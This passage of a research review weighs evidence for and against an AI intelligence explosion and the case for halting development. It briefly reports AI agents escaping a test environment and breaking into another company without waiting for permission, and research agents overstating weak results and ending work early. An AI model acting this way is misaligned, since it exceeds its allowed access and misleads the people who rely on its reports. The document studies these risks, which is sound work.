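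Better data would narrow the range but would not settle the matter. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions, returns measured over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on returns at levels AI has not yet reached. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) says the data that would help most are inside AI companies, and Davidson wants the companies to publish them.

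### Compute as a bottleneck

Even if ideas keep coming, somebody has to test them, and tests use chips. If an AI company's research staff grew a thousandfold overnight, it would still have the same number of chips. Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on both inputs, a simplification, the usual formula for research output is:

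R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour, K is compute, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, extra labour runs into a ceiling, however much of it there is. With compute fixed, output grows by these factors:

| Elasticity | 4 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 31.6 | none |

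In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model the elasticity was well above 1, so labour could replace compute. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, it was close to zero, so labour could hardly replace compute. The dataset is small, and the conclusion reverses depending on which of these two reasonable models is used.

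METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides newer evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed although its training compute was not growing any faster. This is evidence against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, which holds that additional researchers achieve almost nothing without faster growth in compute. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test this milder view.

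In the table, an elasticity of 0.5 limits research output to twice its starting level, however much labour is added. If progress rises in proportion to research output, a twofold speed-up is therefore hard to reconcile with that elasticity. The other elasticities give nearly the same output at four times the labour, although their ceilings are very different, so a company could see no bottleneck for a long time and then reach one.

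Davidson now thinks that better models supply far more research labour than he had assumed, and that research effort produces somewhat more progress. His view has changed least on whether labour can drive progress without extra compute. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "could still go either way".

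Chip supply may also become a bottleneck later. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI compute over the next few years. After that, continued growth would require an economic transformation.

Experiments also take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share q of the hypotheses is productive, the chance of a productive pick is β + (1 − β)q. A perfect researcher (β = 1) is therefore at most ten times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, however hard the problem. In Luuk's simulations, the perfect researcher needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took 100.

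The ceiling follows from the assumption that greater intelligence improves the choice of experiments but never shortens them. Nobody knows the value of β for a human scientist. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital fields, which include AI software research. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that new drugs or machines might come slowly than that new AI software would.

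### Research that resists automation

The loop also needs AI that can do research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the AI-written papers as they would any conference submission.

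The agents did all the engineering without help, but reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents handled the failure of those hypotheses poorly. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and later presented weak negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

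The team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got much the same result, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question. The agents had no option to give up, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. Still, reviewer bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low.

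Epoch AI found a similar gap with a different method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Newer models also fall short of human staff in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

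These results are good evidence that AI could not run a research programme alone in 2026. They are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because progress can speed up greatly while people still choose the questions and AI does most of the rest. Kirgis and colleagues make this point themselves. The failures could also be temporary, since it seems training might fix several of them, such as misjudging how much can be done in six days.

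In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has made impressive advances on famous problems in his field, but he expects one obstacle to last. He argues that AI systems pursue objectives people have given them, while the great changes in science came from new concepts that no existing objective pointed to. He asks what "loss function", the quantity a system learns to reduce, could have led anyone to calculus or quantum mechanics. His argument would be stronger if every round of AI improving AI needed a new paradigm. Companies already know how to measure improvements in AI software, and much of the recent improvement has come from work within a single paradigm.

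### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The authors found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and referrals. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in universities, and five worked elsewhere.

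Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but sixteen doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of these expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Kirgis and colleagues' agents later failed in roughly that way, although only after producing sound first ideas.

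Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen had doubts about explosive growth, so at least eleven of those with doubts must also have named this risk.

Most researchers at the companies saw a clear path to automated research, while those in universities more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate. University researchers also faced pressure, and one PhD student said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

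The numbers describe these 25 people, not the whole field. The sample was not random, only one author developed the categories, and Anthropic's Claude sorted some of the answers. The interviews also predate all of the 2026 evidence.

### Vinge's signs of a plateau

In 1993, Vinge imagined what people would see if no singularity were coming. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most engineers thought, progress in hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work it needed. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". It would probably seem like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, he added that large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly, and that demand for better hardware would drop because no one could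 make use of it.

The early plateau that Vinge described has not happened, but a later one still could. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, funded by hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year. That investment shows what investors expect, and they could be wrong.

### Prevention and disinclination

Chalmers expected human-level AI, then more capable AI, then AI far beyond any human, each on the condition that no "defeater" intervened. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones. Besides disasters, Chalmers listed disinclination and active prevention. Machines as well as people could be disinclined, since an advanced AI might decide that a more capable successor would not serve its interests.

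A disaster would be a poor way to avoid an explosion, so people who find this view reassuring are relying on the other two. Their case is reasonable, because an explosion would require a few organisations to make a series of deliberate choices, such as handing their research to AI and continuing when progress sped up. A government could interrupt them at any stage. When Field and colleagues asked whether companies would keep research-capable AI to themselves, one company researcher replied that "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them".

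Vinge thought preventing the singularity was hopeless. He argued that the economic and military advantage of every advance in automation is so large that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected governments to keep moving towards the singularity even if they were in deadly fear of it.

Some cases fit his answer well. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built technology that could identify strangers from a photograph and had decided not to release it. A small company, Clearview AI, later collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold much the same ability to police forces. In May 2021, Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but held it back from the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT 18 months later, and Google announced a public chatbot within about ten weeks.

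Other cases don't fit. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971. Britain and France built one, Concorde, but only their own national airlines bought it, and the United States lost little by staying out. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and no one has produced a verified cloned baby.

Restraint seems to last when the forbidden thing brings little advantage, or when rivals would easily notice a breach. Automated AI research could bring an enormous advantage, and a company could pursue it on chips it already owns, which rivals would not easily notice. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". Anthropic has held back by restricting what its models can do for outside AI researchers, but this restrains its customers more than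 the company itself. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of research for internal use.

Vinge's answer is therefore strong for AI, but "merely" goes too far, because a delay can be valuable even if a rival eventually ends it. The gap between LaMDA and ChatGPT was eighteen months, which is as long as the safeguard in the earlier examples takes to build. Vinge himself wrote that people still had the freedom to set the initial conditions and make the outcome less harmful, which is an argument for preparing.

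Expecting people to prevent an intelligence explosion can also make prevention less likely. Prevention requires someone to take the danger seriously enough to act, and anyone who assumes that others will do so has less reason to help. Campaigners for prohibition don't assume this, because they think restraint will fail unless people organise to demand it.

### Slow spread through society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that society will have time to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from the later stages of product development, early use, and wide adoption. New methods can appear within months, but the later stages depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly. Electric power brought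 factories little benefit until owners rearranged their buildings and jobs around it, which took decades. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little harm if people don't give it access to anything important, so they would put more effort into limiting AI's power than its intelligence. Luuk's simulations offer some support. When certain steps required slow outside authorisation, a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one in a digital field fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But this assumes that the agent waits for permission, which the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not do.

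The argument that slow adoption will prevent an intelligence explosion has a large gap, because the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are lowest inside an AI company. Such a company invents the methods, builds the tools and is their first user, and it needs no customer's consent to reorganise its own research. Software progress could therefore accelerate there while hospitals and factories were still testing much older systems. Slow adoption would limit how quickly the results changed the wider economy, but it would do less to prevent misuse of a dangerous new ability, because misuse might require only a few users.

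Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped test the idea of automated research in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Its results suit their view, which is a reason to read it with some care. The team also included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, and it released its reviews and much of the underlying material for others to judge.

### What a low probability implies for preparation

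Ege Erdil is one of the few of these sceptics who give a probability. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate in which Erdil puts his median date for full automation at 2040. He still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts that chance above 50%. According to Patel, they agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

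Progress can be dangerously fast without accelerating, as the earlier example with r at 0.7 showed. Ord gives another example, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and never speeds it up further, so each year brings a decade of progress at the old pace. Limits would remove the case for safeguards only if they kept the speed-up well below tenfold. Under Davidson's milder bottleneck view, progress is capped at several times today's pace, which might still be fast enough to require safeguards.

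Sceptics disagree about what to do about the remaining risk. El Louadi thinks attention to superintelligence is a distraction that benefits the largest AI companies, and wants governments to deal with lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power. Thorstad thinks doubts about the growth claims should weaken the arguments for treating AI as a threat to human survival. Luuk doubts that intelligence alone could produce a rapid catastrophe, but wants strict limits on what AI agents may do and know.

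Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient and would help whatever happens. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because they expect that to concentrate power and create single points of failure. They therefore oppose some of the stronger safeguards that other people want ready in advance. But in a joint article with Kokotajlo and others in November 2025, they agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should look out for one. Field and colleagues found a similar pattern among their interviewees, who were split over fixed limits that would trigger a response but almost all favoured more transparency from AI companies.

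## The case for stopping before any warning

Watching for an intelligence explosion is useful only if people act on what they see while there is still time. Some people doubt that anyone will act in time, and want a halt before any sign appears. Their best-known argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he responded to researchers who thought it was too early to work on AI safety and planned to start once artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) was near. He argued that there would never be an event that everyone accepted as a sign that AGI was near.

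In the essay, Yudkowsky asks people to start safety work at once, as they would if they knew that aliens were landing in thirty years, but he doesn't call for a halt. A case for stopping needs a further premise, which he supplied in later work.

### The smoke-filled room

The argument starts from an experiment in which students answered a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room (Latané and Darley, 1968, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*).

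| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |
| Three students, none of them an actor | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the 24 students in those groups reported it, and only one of them in the first four minutes. Others stayed even when the smoke made them cough.

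Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to appear calm while checking the others' reactions, and saw only people who appeared calm. He points out that visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, yet the alarm gets people to leave. In his view, an alarm works by creating common knowledge, which means everyone knows that it is now acceptable to leave and knows that everyone else knows it.

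Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation, that people take others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. If they are right, clearer evidence of danger should prompt people to act, whereas Yudkowsky's explanation implies that better evidence won't help much until people can see that others accept it. The reporting rates fit both explanations, but later work gives some support to Latané and Darley's. *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes research by Peter Fischer and colleagues, who found people more willing to help someone in danger than earlier studies had suggested.

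### Why AI milestones don't settle the question

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that signs of AGI will always be open to dispute. One is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most researchers know less than the leaders of their field, so how hard a problem seems to them is weak evidence of when somebody will solve it.

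Another reason is that the impressive tasks AI masters first tend to be those that need less general ability than people expected. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed that AI had improved, but also that a computer could play chess without much general ability. Sceptics can make the same argument about any later milestone. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists other tasks that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close, including playing Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving. AI has since managed them all, but this did not lead to general agreement that AGI was close.

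Yudkowsky also looked at what leading researchers said would convince them that AGI was near. They wanted to see how to build AGI with the tools they had, or to find that their work no longer felt difficult. But a researcher who can see how to build AGI is very close to having it, and companies pay their best people to work on whatever is still difficult.

He once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months a new paper reached about 70%. In a survey, 352 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all work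 within either 44 or 121 years, depending on how the question was worded.

These examples show that researchers forecast badly, which is as much a problem for people who think AGI is near as for those who think it is far off. They also matter less for an intelligence explosion than for AGI, because an early-warning strategy depends on measuring the speed of progress, not on predicting a date. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he imagined a flood of alarming papers arriving at an increasing pace, but he expected people to go on disagreeing about what it meant.

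### Acting without an alarm

Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but disputes nearly all of the essay's claims about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by impassive actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to.

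*Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes much the same thing. Volunteers sat on a stopped bus in a tunnel while smoke gathered around it. They knew they were taking part in an evacuation experiment, yet they stayed in their seats when a siren sounded. The first nine left only after a recorded voice told them to go to the nearest exit, and the next few didn't get up for another 23 seconds.

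Grace thinks people usually respond to danger without any single alarm. Evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and others find it easier to join them. Her examples include the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, climate change and COVID-19. A reader who replied to the essay also cited COVID-19 and climate change, but as evidence against her, along with the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They can use the same events because Grace is asking whether people act without an alarm, while the reader is asking whether they act in time, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

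Her more useful point is that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must then do. A person who writes such a rule long before any emergency doesn't look frightened, and those who follow it later can say they are only obeying it. An if-then commitment could work the same way. But the tunnel experiment suggests that a signal alone may not be enough, and that somebody with authority has to give the instruction.

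### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up a technology

The idea of stopping before any warning is older than the debate about alarms. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that people should give up whole fields of research before a disaster. He feared technologies whose products can copy themselves, such as engineered germs, molecule-sized robots and, eventually, machines more intelligent than people. He expected little notice, because the last step to self-replication might be much smaller than the last step to the atomic bomb. He also rejected building defences in advance, because he thought a shield strong enough to stop such things would be at least as dangerous as they were.

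The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil took the dangers as seriously as Joy did, and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000), he thought that broad bans would do more harm than good. They would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases, and drive research underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. He also doubted that anyone could ban nanotechnology as a field, because the miniaturisation of all kinds of technology was leading to it.

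Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids a particular dangerous feature and lets the rest of the field continue. Under one proposed guideline, nanotechnologists would not build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal was to make replicators get their instructions from a secure central server, so that its operators could withhold them.

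He took comfort that computer viruses had caused damage worth less than a thousandth of the benefits of computers and networks. This comparison doesn't help much with Joy's worst cases, because people learned to defend against computer viruses through many survivable outbreaks, and a first failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

### Prohibition until safety is shown

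That fear is central to the modern case for a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's knowledge would kill everyone, which is the premise missing from the 2017 essay. They want the whole world to hold off on building one until people know how to make it safe.

People who favor stopping before any warning don't expect a disaster to change minds in time. MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online material, argues that a hostile superintelligence would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down, so any disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. People could then treat the disaster as a fault in that one system, fix it and carry on. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers some possible warning shots, including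 pandemics caused by AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none would bring an adequate response.

The book's online material includes a draft treaty, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team helped prepare. A treaty suits the book's argument better than national laws, because if any superintelligence would kill everyone, it doesn't matter which country builds it.

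The Statement on Superintelligence has much wider support. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025 in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was a call for a ban, not a temporary pause like the one campaigners sought in 2023.

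The signatories include Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 names, including five Nobel laureates, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hinton also co-wrote the paper with Chan and colleagues that proposes measures for governments to activate as evidence emerges, so the same person can support both approaches.

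According to its introduction, the *Statement on Superintelligence* aims "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's terms, the organisers are trying to make it socially safe to object, rather than waiting for an event to make it so. Opposition also seems common among the public. In polling quoted in the discussion of plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development, while 64% wanted no superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe.

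The Statement reverses an if-then commitment. Development would stop until evidence of safety allowed it to resume, so uncertainty would prolong the halt. This protects against the possibility that no warning comes, but it depends on a consensus that may be just as hard to reach as agreement on a warning. An intelligence explosion could begin with systems well short of superintelligence, so to prevent one, the prohibition would also have to cover the automated research that leads to superintelligence.

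The 2024 red line against AI improving itself or other AI without human involvement applies directly to that research. Like Kurzweil's guideline, it forbids one dangerous feature and leaves the rest of the field alone. Clymer and colleagues, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, report that it requires both explicit human approval and human assistance. Field and colleagues quote a version that requires only approval. Under that version, a manager could approve a year of automated research with one signature, and the research would run as fast as before. If people also had to help at every step, their working speed would limit its pace, provided they did a substantial share of the work.

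Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether such red lines would work. A former company researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". One interviewee said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. Another doubted that anyone could define self-improvement, since even software that optimises other software might count. Timing was also a problem, because a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

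### Missing warnings and disputed warnings

The case for stopping before any warning combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that there will be no warning. The second is that there will be warnings, but people won't agree on what they mean.

The events of 2026 count against the first claim, at least for the early stages. METR measured a rough doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress, and OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company. Clymer and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that growing automation was unlikely to catch developers off guard, but might well surprise governments, which could not track AI used only inside a company. Warnings could still fail later. Yudkowsky gave a substantial probability to a breakthrough with few signs outside a secret project, and nothing in 2026 rules that out. The 2026 warnings also don't test MIRI's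 claim about superintelligence, because they all came from weaker systems.

The same events are more direct evidence on the second claim, and they mostly support it. People who knew about the speed-up drew very different conclusions. Davidson thought the evidence favoured acceleration but did not settle the question. Amodei wanted a slower pace but thought a general stop was infeasible and undesirable. Häggström thought Amodei's first steps were wholly inadequate.

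Despite the lack of agreement, Anthropic let in outside evaluators and delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Grace described roughly this process, although these steps fall far short of a halt.

Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that the heads of major AI groups would keep publishing articles against worrying about AI until the very end. Instead, Amodei has written two essays calling for a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief scientist helped write a paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. One said that people in universities feared losing funding if they raised it.

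So the embarrassment has faded most inside the companies, but they have kept building. A student who leaves a smoky room risks only a little embarrassment, while a company that stops risks losing its market to a rival. Even a warning that everyone accepted would not remove that risk. This strengthens the case for binding rules and weakens the idea that a good enough alarm would solve the problem.

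Yudkowsky also argues against waiting by citing what he calls the law of continued failure, which says that a government that handles a danger very badly today will not handle it well after the next shock. But this also counts against a halt, since a world that can't agree to act after a warning seems even less likely to agree before one. Supporters of a halt can reply that agreements take years to build, so the work has to start before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

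The time available supports them on that point. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and in the earlier example with r at 2, no signal at the starting pace could give more than 20.5 months' notice. This is a reason to begin preparing now, but it is a reason to stop only if, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, preparation cannot make a superintelligence safe with anything like present methods. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the whole fire-alarm argument and still build safeguards while development continues.

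### Enforcement and lost benefits

The most common objection to a halt is that nobody could enforce it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy, points out that governments failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. It questions whether anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that also bring great benefits. It calls a voluntary ban a utopian fantasy and a coercive one a "frightening dystopia". Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also thought that enforcing red lines would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. If only careful countries stopped, they would hand the lead to the others, as Vinge warned.

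Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a university review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, expresses similar doubt. The reviewers agree that AI companies and governments are being driven recklessly forward, but they are not optimistic that anyone can delay superintelligence worldwide.

The objection is weaker for the most advanced AI than it was for Joy's technologies. A student might one day engineer a germ in a college laboratory, but training a leading AI model takes a huge number of chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. This advantage may not last, because better algorithms would let companies build more capable systems under the same limit on computing power. A halt would therefore be easier to enforce early, and a lasting one would have to keep tightening that limit or restrict research on algorithms as well.

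Kurzweil's objection about lost benefits is harder to answer, because people who die while a treatment is delayed gain nothing from it when the ban ends. The Future of Life Institute replies that the Statement allows AI tools that help people flourish and solve pressing problems, so the only loss is what superintelligence would add. That loss could still be large if superintelligence would find cures that lesser systems can't. Supporters of a halt can answer that a delayed benefit may still arrive, while human extinction is permanent, but how much delay this justifies depends on how likely extinction is.

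A halt that gives up fewer of AI's benefits is usually harder to enforce. A ban on all large training runs would be relatively easy to check, because inspectors could look for big clusters of chips running together, but it would stop useful systems along with dangerous ones. A ban only on AI that improves AI would preserve most of the benefits, but inspectors would have to know what each company was using its chips for and how much of the AI development its staff were still doing.

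## Whether the approach can be measured in time

An early-warning strategy needs much the same information as a ban on AI that improves AI, and needs it months before the danger arrives. Outsiders can see several indicators, but most change late. AI companies can see earlier signs internally, and they decide how much to publish.

### Signs in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus devised some of the first formal tests. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he reasoned that if computers were about to push economic growth up without limit, ordinary statistics should already show productivity growing faster, capital earning a larger share of income, and computers and software making up more of that capital. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

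These tests suit a transformation that spreads through the economy as it grows. A software-driven explosion would start inside a few companies, and national statistics would show it only after other firms had bought and used the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It warns that AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems operated outside the company that built them.

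AI companies' revenue should react sooner than national statistics, but it can mislead too. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026. But the total sped up because Anthropic, which had been growing ten times a year, became a larger part of it, while OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year.

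An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. One company earns 90 and triples its revenue each year, while another earns 10 and increases its revenue tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's quarterly revenue growth had fallen from about 144% to about 47%. In the same quarter, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. Revenue also depends on prices, rivals and the number of chips available to serve customers, so its growth can slow while research speeds up.

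### Milestones as canaries

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone looked for earlier signs in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. They proposed asking experts which milestones lie between present AI and some outcome of concern, and mapping how those milestones depend on one another. A milestone that many others depend on is a canary, because reaching it could lead to rapid progress on several fronts at once. Flexible memory was one candidate for human-level AI.

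A canary can in principle give a warning before progress speeds up, which a measure of speed cannot. But the experts' map of how AI could reach the outcome has to be right, and AI may take a route that none of them drew. Somebody also has to decide when AI has reached a milestone such as flexible memory, and people could argue for years over whether a language model that keeps notes in a file has it.

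### Benchmarks and the length of tasks

Benchmarks replace that argument with a score. Their main fault is saturation, which happens when models score so close to the maximum that a better model can't score much higher. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, wunan, pointed out that Anthropic described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. A harder test solves the problem for a while, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones, so a change in the pace of progress may be missed if it happens between two tests.

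METR tries to avoid this by measuring AI against the time people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's time horizon.

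A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and an agent with that horizon still fails at many tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison were new to each task, so they worked more slowly than a company's own staff would. The tasks are also neat, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

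METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, and it measures public models, which companies may have used internally for some time before release. In May 2026 it added a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set had too few tasks that long.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Both kinds are expensive to test. Timing a month-long task means paying an expert for a month, and if a computer can't check the answer, another expert has to judge it.

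Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the result. Choosing a new research direction is harder to train because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

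This makes task length an uncertain guide to an intelligence explosion. The loop could run without people only if AI had this kind of judgement. A graph of checkable tasks could climb steeply for years while the loop still depended on people, or it could look normal in the month when a model acquired that judgement.

### How much faster researchers work

A more direct approach is to measure how much AI helps AI researchers, and the best method is an experiment. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

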